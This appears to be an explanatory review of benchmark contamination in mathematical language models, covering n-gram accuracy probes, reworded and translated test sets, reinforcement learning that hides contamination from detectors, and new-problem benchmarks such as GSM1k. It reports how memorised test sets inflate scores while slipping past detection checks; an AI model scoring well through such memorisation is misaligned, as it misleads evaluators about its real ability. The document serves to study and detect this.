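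Testing a paraphrased copy of each benchmark would have helped show how many flags came from predictable text. The makers could also have published the average 5-gram accuracy, which is more sensitive than a count of perfect scores and which they must have nearly computed already.

Another option is to set the threshold from known cases, as Hidayat and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. Training an open base model on half of an olympiad benchmark and holding back the rest would show how often the test misses a leak or raises a false alarm.

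## Which kinds of contamination does the probe miss?

N-gram accuracy can miss contamination for two reasons. The model may have trained on something other than the published solution, such as a reworded copy or only the final answer. Or it may have trained on the published text but fail to reproduce it, because of later training or the way the tester has to prompt it.

### A test set in a different format

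The clearest miss is Aquila2-34B. Its developers accidentally trained it on the whole GSM8K test set, yet none of the 1,319 test problems has all five hits. One reason Xu and colleagues found is that the model consistently wrote "The answer is" where the benchmark has `####` before the final answer, probably because its training copy used that phrase. The table shows how many test problems had each number of hits, with Qwen-7B for comparison. The last two columns are 5-gram accuracies in per cent.

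| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Original text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 317 | 579 | 381 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 22.24 | 15.31 |
| Qwen-7B | 315 | 580 | 381 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 22.30 | 20.40 |

A problem is flagged only if it gets five hits, so if one starting point always fails, no problem is flagged. For Aquila2-34B, the point just before the `####` always fails. A match at the first starting point is also nearly impossible for most models, because the prompt is so short. A match is realistic at only the other three points, which fits the maximum of three hits in the table.

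The average still counts the hits at those three points. If the other two never match, Aquila2-34B's accuracy at those three is about 37% on the original text and 26% on the paraphrases. The paraphrased solutions also end with `####`, so the model misses the same two points in both versions. This lowers both averages by the same factor, so the relative drop stays at 31%. Models that appear clean drop by at most 8% on this split.

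The comparison with Qwen-7B shows that the paraphrases are essential here, because only the scores on the paraphrased text distinguish a model that trained on the entire test set from one with little sign of having done so. The two rows of counts on the original text are so similar that they look like a copying error, but each reproduces its own model's published average, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

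The `####` explains only some of the missing flags. Even if Aquila2-34B had matched both dead points every time, the probe would have flagged only the 42 problems with three hits, or 3% of the test set. The training copy may also have differed from the benchmark in other ways, or the model may have seen each problem too few times to learn its exact wording.

Looser scoring doesn't correct the undercount, because "The answer is" shares almost nothing with `####`. With ROUGE-L, one problem reaches four hits and none reaches five. A better remedy is to convert the benchmark to the format the model learned and rerun the test. Xu and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the format, but a tester can sometimes infer it from the model's wrong predictions. The same substitution at the same place in hundreds of problems suggests that the training set was reformatted.

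### Paraphrased and translated copies

A developer can also reword the entire benchmark. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite each test question, trying again if a contamination detector could still link the new version to the original. Training on a reworded GSM8K test set raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the original questions from 28.7% to 95.3%, and Llama 2 7B's from 14.6% to 86.7%.

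In one question, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", which the reworded version changes to "produce 16 eggs each day". The two versions share no run of five words, so memorising the new wording perfectly would do little to help a model reproduce the old one. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained on altered test questions will not complete the originals.

The probe can probably detect some contamination from paraphrased solutions, because it checks runs of only five tokens. Rewording usually leaves the calculations in a solution unchanged, so a model that learned them from a paraphrase could reproduce them when tested on the original. Training Mistral-7B on original GSM8K items more than doubled its n-gram accuracy on paraphrases of them, and we expect training on paraphrases to have some effect on accuracy on the originals.

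Paraphrased training data is a bigger problem for the relative drop, which relies on the original being more familiar to the model than the paraphrase. If a developer trained on paraphrases by GPT-3.5 or a similar model, the paraphrased reference set may be more familiar than the original. The drop would then be small or even negative, and the model would look unusually clean. A tester who suspects this should compare the model's raw score with other models' scores on the same text.

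Translation hides even more of the wording. Yao and colleagues took two multilingual models and trained copies of each on a benchmark's test set, either in English or in one of seven other languages. They then tested the models in English. All three benchmarks that they used are multiple-choice, so for n-gram accuracy the text to reproduce was the list of answer options. The results on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, were as follows, in per cent:

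| Model | Added training | Correct answers | N-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 42.01 | 8.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | English test set | 97.78 | 45.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Translated test set, seven languages | 81.71 to 95.14 | 5.15 to 8.09 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | None | 38.99 | 20.98 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | English test set | 95.61 | 44.31 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Translated test set, seven languages | 77.01 to 90.38 | 7.05 to 11.97 |

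Training on a translation at least doubled the share of correct answers in most cases, but n-gram accuracy fell below that of the original model in 41 of the 42 combinations of model, benchmark and language. The paper doesn't explain this fall, but training on text in another language probably made the English wording less likely. Qwen1.5-7B's relatively high starting score may also reflect earlier exposure to MathQA in English, and the new training may then have weakened the effect of that exposure.

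An outside tester can't use the fall as a warning sign, because it is visible only in comparison with the model as it was before. The tester could translate the benchmark and test in that language, but the translation would have to use much the same wording as the developer's. Worked solutions may be somewhat easier to detect than answer options, since formulas look the same in every language.

### Exposure without the published solution

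A model trained on the problems but not their solutions may have a higher average n-gram accuracy, especially on GSM8K, where the problem can be longer than the solution, but it will rarely predict all five n-grams in an example correctly.

Exposure to the final answer alone is even harder to detect. Contest answer keys often list only problem numbers and answers, so a model that learned one could give the right answer without knowing any of the solution's text. The answer usually comes at the end of the solution, where the prompt already contains nearly all of the working, so we would expect any competent model to predict it correctly even without having seen the key.

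Reinforcement learning creates a similar situation on a larger scale. Pre-training or ordinary fine-tuning on a published solution makes its wording more likely. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The developer needs only the problem and its answer, so any solution the model memorises will be one it wrote itself.

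Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, tested whether existing detectors can find this kind of exposure. They mixed half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems into a large training set and kept the other half unseen. They also repeated the experiment with two sets of logic puzzles. Perplexity, Min-K% and CDD all performed close to chance, even though the researchers applied them to the model's own answers instead of the published ones. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so those results are noisy, but the explanation based on the training objective doesn't depend on them.

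Tao and colleagues' own detector has the model solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and compares how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have settled on one solution path during training. They report that this method beats the older detectors by a wide margin, but it needs token probabilities. They did not include n-gram accuracy, and there is no obvious way for it to work here, since the training did not use the published solution.

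Contamination that the probe misses may not always raise scores much. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, a short period of reinforcement learning gave about the same scores whether or not it included benchmark problems. The model built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.7% over six benchmarks with the benchmark problems and 40.5% without them.

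Fine-tuning on solutions by another model had a much larger effect. The same paper reports results for four models that already reasoned at length and were then trained on benchmark questions with reasoning written by a stronger model. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, improved its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. A test of whether the models could complete the problem text barely distinguished the problems they had trained on from the rest. Its scores for the four models were between 50.3 and 56.6, where 50 is chance. N-gram accuracy on the published solutions would probably do no better, because the models had trained on different solutions.

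### Why olympiad problems are difficult for the test

An olympiad problem often has several correct solutions online, and each website may format them differently. For example, Gao and colleagues took 888 of Omni-MATH's 4,428 problems from the AoPS forum, where any user can post a solution. To be reasonably sure of the answer, they kept a problem only if they could collect at least three answers and the answers agreed. The benchmark therefore includes only one of the several solutions on the forum for each of these problems.

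Differences between the published solutions to a problem don't matter much if a model has memorised all of them, because the prompt includes the start of the benchmark's version, which may be enough to steer the model to the right continuation. They matter more if the training data came from another site, or if the model memorised only the most popular solution.

The probe may also miss contamination from the forum posts that supplied some of Omni-MATH's solutions. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 reformat these user-posted solutions so that each ended with a boxed final answer. If GPT-4 also changed the wording, the exact text in Omni-MATH did not exist before the benchmark was made. The models they tested for contamination are older than the benchmark, so for the forum problems, these models could have seen only the original posts. The test could detect only as much of those posts as survived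 the reformatting.

Most of the other problems come from the contests' own pages. Gao and colleagues downloaded the PDFs and converted them to LaTeX with a program called MathPix. A model may have trained on the same PDF after a different conversion, or on a version that somebody typed by hand. Here are three ways to write the same invented line:

- `Let $n \geq 2$ be an integer.`
- `Let $n\ge2$ be an integer.`
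- `Let n ≥ 2 be an integer.`

All three look alike to a reader, but they split into different tokens. A model can partly adapt, because the prompt shows which notation the benchmark uses. If `\geq` has already appeared twice, the model will probably use it a third time, even if its training copy used something else. The prompt gives it less evidence when a symbol appears for the first time.

Small differences of this kind reduce the number of flagged problems far more than they reduce average accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised a solution perfectly, but one token in ten differs in the benchmark's version. If these differences are spread at random, the model will match 59% of 5-grams (0.9⁵) and will match all five in a problem only 7% of the time (0.59⁵). Even if every problem in a benchmark were memorised in this way, 93% would pass as clean. The low flagged rates on Omni-MATH, 0.70%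 at most, are therefore compatible with a good deal of memorisation from other copies.

### Does later training hide memorisation?

Nearly all models that people use have been trained further after pretraining. In *OlympicArena*, after Yi-34B was tuned for chat, the probe no longer flagged most of the problems it had flagged before. This may only be because the tuned model no longer continues a half-finished solution, but further training can also weaken the memorisation itself.

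There is some evidence for such forgetting. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* took models whose pre-training data included copies of the MATH test set and fine-tuned them on the training split. For some of the contaminated models, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the test solutions rose. On unseen, altered problems, the loss fell in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were thus getting better at this kind of text in general while partly forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

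A change of format can't explain this, because the fine-tuning data used the same layout as the copies in pre-training. Like n-gram accuracy, the loss measures the model's predictions when it has the original text up to each token. So we would expect n-gram accuracy to fall as well, at least where the correct tokens are no longer the model's top predictions. The same paper reports that additional pre-training on fresh data weakens the effect of contamination.

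Reinforcement learning can hide the signs of contamination while preserving much of its benefit to benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, together with solutions from a stronger model. A detector based on the average log-probability of the model's answers scored 75.5, where 50 is chance. The researchers then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using only clean problems. The detector's score fell to 61.3 and approached 50 with more GRPO steps.

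In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. A rule called clipping keeps training stable by limiting the influence of answers whose probability has already changed a lot. According to the paper's analysis, clipping mostly affects unusual correct answers, which are more common for problems the model hasn't seen. The model then learns mainly from ordinary correct answers and becomes nearly as confident on unseen problems as on seen ones. An experiment without clipping supports this account, since the detector's score fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

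The contaminated model did not lose its advantage to the same extent. Before GRPO, it scored 8.8 percentage points higher than a model with clean fine-tuning. When both models had gone through GRPO on clean problems, it was still 5.0 points ahead. (The paper gives 7.1 points, because it compares the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean one before it.)

These results concern the model's confidence in its own answers, so they apply to n-gram accuracy only by analogy. A model can become equally confident on all problems and still remember a published solution. But reinforcement learning also rewards the model for writing in its own way, and it doesn't reward the model for continuing to rank the published wording first.

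The effect of contamination on a model's score can also disappear and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four small models on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test set. Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score jumped during training on the copies, then fell back to the level of the clean version as training continued. They then trained both versions on the GSM8K training split, with either fine-tuning or GRPO. The gap between the versions reappeared, and was usually more than 2 percentage points, although the new training contained no test questions.

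The individual gaps are small. With 1,319 questions, the 95% confidence interval for such a difference is nearly 4 points in each direction if we treat the two scores as independent, as the paper does. This interval leaves out the variation between training runs. The result is credible because the gaps are in the same direction across different models, and on a programming benchmark too.

Kocyigit and Yildirim did not check whether the models could reproduce any solutions, but their results suggest that a model can keep something useful from a test set long after the obvious signs of contamination have gone. It is best to test every available version, because the final model may no longer show those signs and the base model will not show anything the developer added during tuning.

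### Can the test still be run on commercial models?

Xu and colleagues recommend n-gram accuracy for closed models, but it works as intended only if the service continues plain text. Many commercial models are available only through a chat interface, where the tester has to ask for a continuation. The model may then start a fresh explanation or refuse to recite the text word for word, or a filter may cut the answer short, and each of these counts as a miss.

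Instructing a model to reproduce a text can reveal much less memorisation than letting the model continue it. Yao and colleagues also tried guided prompting, which hides one answer option and instructs the model to fill it in, on a LLaMA3-8B model they had trained on the English test questions of MMLU. The model's n-gram accuracy was 73.34%, so it had clearly memorised the text. With guided prompting, it supplied the right option in only 4.8% of cases, compared with 8.2% before the training. A chat model might do better, because LLaMA3-8B is a base model and not good at following instructions.

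The probe is also harder to use on models that reason before they answer, because the visible answer comes after hidden text instead of directly after the tester's prompt. Some services don't let users choose greedy decoding, so the same prompt can give a hit one day and a miss the next. The tester can repeat each prompt several times and report how often it matches, but this is a different score and can't be compared with published ones.

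None of this is a serious obstacle for models with downloadable weights, because the tester can leave out the chat format, supply the raw text and read off the model's rankings. The recall tests in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used recent base models.

On a closed chat model, the test can still produce a convincing positive result if the model writes out long stretches of a distinctive solution, however unusual the prompt. A low score is much harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues flagged only two Omni-MATH problems for GPT-4o, which could mean that the model had memorised very little or that it didn't continue the text as a base model would.

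A control text would help to show whether a low score reflects a lack of memorisation or prompts that fail to elicit it. The tester could use the same prompts on a passage that the model has almost certainly memorised, such as a famous speech that is out of copyright. If the model can't continue that either, the prompts don't work and the low score on the benchmark is uninformative. If it can, the low score is some evidence that the model hasn't memorised the solutions, although a model may be more likely to recite a speech than to copy out someone else's solution to a problem it can solve itself. The tester should report refusals separately from wrong continuations, since a refusal gives no information about what the model has memorised.

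## Does reproducing a solution mean that the benchmark score is inflated?

Reproducing a solution does not necessarily mean that the benchmark score is inflated, because a model may be able to recite the published solution to a problem that it could also solve without having seen that solution. The score is inflated only if the model would have scored lower without the exposure.

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of a benchmark's problems and always answers these correctly. If it could have solved a share q of them anyway, the exposure raises its score by

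$$\text{inflation}=m(1-q)$$

If a model has memorised 20% of the benchmark, its score rises by 14 percentage points if it could have solved 30% of those problems without memorisation, but by only 1 point if it could have solved 95% of them. Its n-gram accuracy could be the same in both cases.

The actual gain can be smaller than the formula predicts. On a benchmark, the model is given only the problem, so it can diverge from the memorised text early and never return to it. On Omni-MATH, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solved only 12 of its 31 flagged problems.

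### Adding copies of a test set to the training data

The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, which trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including its solutions. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the copies replaced web text instead of adding to the total, so models of the same size differed only in the mix of their training data.

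With greedy decoding, up to 10 copies hardly changed the share of correct answers. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and came close to 100% with the most copies.

The loss on the test solutions (the logarithm of perplexity) fell with far fewer copies. The researchers extrapolated from the clean models that no amount of extra computation on uncontaminated text would bring this loss below 3.594, a perplexity of about 36. Almost all the models with even one copy got below that. A few copies can therefore clearly lower a model's loss on the test solutions without raising its benchmark score.

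The extrapolated floor is probably not a real limit, though. Mistral-7B has a perplexity of 2.41 on the MATH test solutions and shows little sign of having memorised them. It trained on different data, and a curve fitted to five very small models may not hold for a model 20 times larger than the biggest of them.

The researchers also tested the models on two altered versions of the test set. One reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and the answers. With enough copies, the largest model could answer nearly every original question, but it never scored above 0.04% (2 of 5,000 problems) on either altered version.

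These models couldn't do the mathematics. With no copies, the largest one scored 0.04% on the reworded problems and 0% on those with new numbers. In the formula above, q is about 0, so the whole score was inflation. The experiment shows that recall alone can produce an almost perfect score, but not how much recall adds when a model can already solve most of the problems.

Larger models also seem to carry memorised answers over to new wordings, as Llama 2 13B did after Yang and colleagues trained it on reworded GSM8K questions. A reworded benchmark could give such a model an inflated score too. Changing the numbers in the questions is a better test because the memorised answer is then wrong.

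The threshold of about 100 copies doesn't carry over to modern models either. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up roughly 0.001%. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, so the threshold for modern models could be higher or lower. The paper warns that results from models of up to 344 million parameters may not extrapolate.

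### How long a solution can a model recite?

To get an answer purely by recitation, a model has to stay on the memorised text until the answer appears. The same paper estimates the chance of this from the model's average loss at the t-th token, given the correct text before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_t\approx E+A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

The second term is the uncertainty that shrinks as the model sees more of the text and has more context for recognising it. A sets the size of this term, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. E is the uncertainty that remains however much context the model has.

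Multiplying the token probabilities amounts to adding up the losses. Replacing that sum with an integral from 1 to T gives the probability of sampling all T tokens correctly:

$$P(T)\approx\exp\left(-E(T-1)-\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

Every additional token is another chance to go wrong, but it also makes the next token easier to predict. Depending on which effect is stronger, the paper distinguishes three regimes:

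- **Exponentially fast decoherence** (E above 0). The risk per token never disappears, so the chance of a complete recitation shrinks by a roughly constant factor with every token. This is typical of models with little or no contamination.
- **Brittle memorisation** (E close to 0, α at most 1). The risk per token shrinks towards zero, but too slowly. The chance of a complete recitation falls less steeply than in the first regime, but it still approaches zero for very long solutions.
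- **Deterministic lock-in** (E close to 0, α above 1). The risk shrinks so quickly that the chance levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), however long the solution is. This happens with heavy contamination.

The following values are invented to show the difference, with A = 0.2 throughout:

| Regime | E | α | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially fast decoherence | 0.02 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.02% | practically 0 |
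| Brittle memorisation | 0 | 0.8 | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| Deterministic lock-in | 0 | 1.5 | 70% | 68% | 68% |

"Deterministic" is a slight exaggeration, since the model fails about a third of the time in this example. Nearly all of these failures happen near the beginning, where there is little text to identify the solution.

The formula describes an average over all test solutions, and individual solutions can behave differently. In the largest and most contaminated models, the loss rose again at late tokens, probably because only the longest solutions get that far (100 of the 5,000 reach token 800) and these are harder to memorise.

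### Recitation is fragile when the model samples

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, and at 1 the model samples according to its own probabilities. The paper argues that a temperature of τ changes α to about α/τ. A model with α = 0.8 is in the brittle regime at a temperature of 1, but at 0.5 its effective α is about 1.6, which puts it in the lock-in regime.

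In the experiment, scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, to the level of an uncontaminated model. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

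N-gram accuracy uses greedy decoding, while many benchmark runs sample at a higher temperature. The test can therefore find a memorised solution that the model would rarely reproduce during the benchmark itself.

High temperature, which the paper calls a "truth serum" for contaminated models, would be an unreliable test on its own, because sampling also lowers the scores of models that have memorised little. With up to 10 copies, scores fell by a factor of about 2. A tester would have to compare the fall on the benchmark with the fall on new problems of similar difficulty.

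### Answering a problem with the end cut off

Wu and colleagues looked for signs of memory in models that can do mathematics. Besides checking whether a model could complete a truncated problem, they let it continue writing and checked whether the correct answer appeared. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding and no chat format, by how much of the problem the model saw:

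| Model | Test set | All | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
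| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 53.6% on truncated problems with Llama-3.1-8B's 2.4%. This comparison is unfair because the Llama base model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly in this set-up, so we can't infer from its low score on truncated ones whether it had memorised them. Its instruction-tuned version is a better comparison. Given 60% of the text, it kept about a third of its score on the complete problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

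The AIME rows are more striking, although each contest has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four AIME 2024 problems correctly whether it was given the whole text or less than half of it. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, its correct answers fell from five to one and then to none as it was given less of the text. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing four correctly is very unlikely.

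The same model also shows that memorising a problem may not help to answer it. When given 80% of the text, it completed 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, but answered only four. Some of the 17 endings may have been easy to guess, since it also completed five from AIME 2025. Even so, it had probably memorised several problems that it couldn't solve.

A correct answer to a truncated problem doesn't prove that the model needs its memory to solve the full problem. In one MATH-500 example, Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then worked through to the answer, 7. The model must have recalled the question, but it could have found the answer without memory by counting the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1.

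The newer Qwen3 models provide a useful comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Both rows are for MATH-500:

| Model | Completes the problem exactly, 60% shown | Correct answers, 60% shown | Correct answers, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4 | 24.8 | 74.0 |

After tuning, the model completed far fewer partial problems but scored exactly the same on full ones, so the rate of recitation was a poor guide to the score. Perhaps the tuned model could solve the full problems without recalling the text, or perhaps it still used what it had memorised without reciting it. The set-up probably understates the tuned model's ability, since it left out the chat format and limited answers to 4,096 tokens.

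Wu and colleagues' sampling results fit the idea that recall is fragile. When they switched from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.5% on complete problems (a relative loss of 5%) and from 41.2% to 31.0% when it saw only 40% of each problem (a relative loss of 25%). However, a model that has to reconstruct the rest of the problem before solving it also generates more text, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

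### Did random rewards teach Qwen to reason?

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning improves Qwen models' scores on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. Other researchers had reported this result, and Wu and colleagues reproduced it for random rewards on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using rewards that were 1 or 0 with equal probability. The same training did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or made it worse.

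One explanation is that Qwen had memorised the benchmark and the training helped it retrieve the answers. Another is that Qwen is so strong at mathematics that almost any training helps. To test these explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's training data. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, consists of calculations of 1 to 20 steps that use whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them.

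Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step and once with 10-step calculations. Rewards for accurate answers produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination, and that claims about reinforcement learning should be tested on clean benchmarks and more than one family of models.

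The advice is sound, but the explanation is less certain. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from formatting. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the official chat format and 72.2% without it, so a model that learned only to handle that format could gain more than 20 points. Wu and colleagues recognise this, but they attribute the 72.2% largely to memory, which is the point in dispute.

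RandomCalculation is also a very different kind of test. Its answers are often long decimals, and it has no word problems, geometry or proofs. Random rewards might fail there for reasons unrelated to contamination. New contest problems about as difficult as those in MATH would be a better control.

Wu and colleagues also propose a mechanism based on the clipping rule in GRPO. They argue that, with random rewards, the rule pulls a token's probability back once it has moved more than 20% from its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pulls it down. Random rewards would therefore strengthen tokens that were already very likely. The tokens of a memorised answer are very likely, but so are those of an answer the model can easily work out, so the mechanism is compatible with both explanations.

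### New problems in the style of GSM8K

GSM1k measures inflation more directly because its 1,205 problems resemble those in GSM8K and were new to every model in the study. In the latest version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Their summary on the website of their company, Scale AI, still has a maximum of 13%, which seems to come from an earlier version.

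With sets of this size, a difference of 3 or 4 points for a single model could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when a whole family shows the same pattern, as the Phi and Mistral models did at almost every size. The leading models in mid-2024 showed little or no drop.

In Xu and colleagues' n-gram test, Mistral-7B had a train-test gap of only 1.0 point on GSM8K. A model from a family with inflated GSM8K scores can therefore show almost no sign of the inflation in its n-gram accuracy.

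A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen GSM8K. They think this is more likely than the company having kept only its largest model's training data clean.

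They also checked whether the models that assign the highest probability to GSM8K's text had the largest drops. For each model, they computed the test set's log-probability per character, to allow comparison between models with different tokenizers. This measure is closely related to perplexity, so it is the study's closest equivalent to a test of memorisation.

The relationship was positive but weak. The main text gives a rank correlation of 0.36, while the abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6. The main text is more likely to be right, because the paper also reports a Kendall's tau, another rank measure, of 0.29, and tau would normally be higher if the correlation were 0.6.

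Several models show how far the two can come apart:

| Model | Probability of GSM8K text | Drop on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma models | High | Minimal |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | Relatively low | Among the largest |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Lowest of all | Similar to the Instruct version |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | Highest of all | Similar to the base version |

The Llemma models are the clearest case of exposure to a benchmark without an inflated score, because their training data is public and contains a very small number of GSM8K examples. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Math-Shepherd's reward model passed on information about correct GSM8K reasoning, even if the problems themselves were not in the training data. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

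### Contests held after a model's release

Balunovic and colleagues also used MathArena's results on new contests to estimate score inflation on older ones. They compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to account for any difference in difficulty. For example, a model that matches the top 10% of contestants in one year should also match the top 10% in the other.

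Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded the prediction by nearly 60 points. The difference was much smaller for HMMT.

A margin of 10 to 20 points is only three to six problems, which would not be convincing for one model. Finding it in many models isn't much more convincing, because they were all tested on the same problems, some of which may be easier for language models than for people. But the margin is consistent with the completion test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced far more endings from AIME 2024 than from AIME 2025.

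Those scores date from early 2025, and this kind of test has since become too easy for the best models. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks on the new problems in July 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports perfect scores from two Chinese companies.

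For a model that solves new olympiad problems this well, q in the inflation formula is close to 1, so memorising the whole benchmark would hardly raise its score. Contamination of GSM8K, MATH and older contests now matters mostly for smaller and weaker models, and for research that uses those models, such as the work on random rewards.

MathArena has moved on accordingly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes its contest benchmarks as deprecated, though still available. The project now maintains three sets of research-level problems, with dates from December 2025 to October 2026:

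| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | Final answers to research-level questions | 387 |
| BrokenArXiv | Reliability | 415 |
| ArXivLean | Formal proofs that a computer can check | 140 |

The difficulty is higher, but the principle of using problems newer than the models is the same.

### Which tests together would show that a score rests on memory?

The best evidence would link memorisation to correct answers problem by problem. A tester could use n-gram accuracy to divide a benchmark into problems whose solutions the model can reproduce and problems whose solutions it can't. The model would then answer every problem twice, once in its original form and once with new numbers. The results might look like these invented ones:

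| Problems | Number | Correct, original | Correct, new numbers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution reproduced | 200 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Solution not reproduced | 800 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The 5-point fall in the second row may only mean that the new numbers are slightly harder to work with. If so, the first row's fall is 25 points larger than difficulty alone would explain, which is 50 of the 200 problems, and about 5 points of the model's overall score of 62% would come from memorisation. If both rows had fallen by 5 points, the model would have memorised 200 solutions with no visible benefit to its score.

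The tester should give the same two versions to a model that probably never saw the benchmark. If that model's accuracy also falls much more on the first group, those problems are just harder to solve with new numbers. A model that often gives the original answer to an altered problem is probably recalling it.

This comparison would tend to underestimate the inflation. N-gram accuracy misses some memorised solutions, which would increase the fall in the second group. It also flags some predictable solutions that the model never memorised, which would reduce the fall in the first group.

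A matched set of new problems such as GSM1k is therefore a useful second check, because it doesn't depend on knowing which solutions the model memorised. It can also reveal inflation from answer keys, reworded copies or reinforcement learning. But it can't show which of these caused a large drop in score on the new problems, even when n-gram accuracy is low.

The tester should first run the benchmark's own solutions through the grading program. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that a widely used program marked only about 70% of MATH's published solutions as correct, because it removed the `\boxed{}` command before trying to read the answer. An error like this could easily be larger than the inflation the tester is trying to measure.
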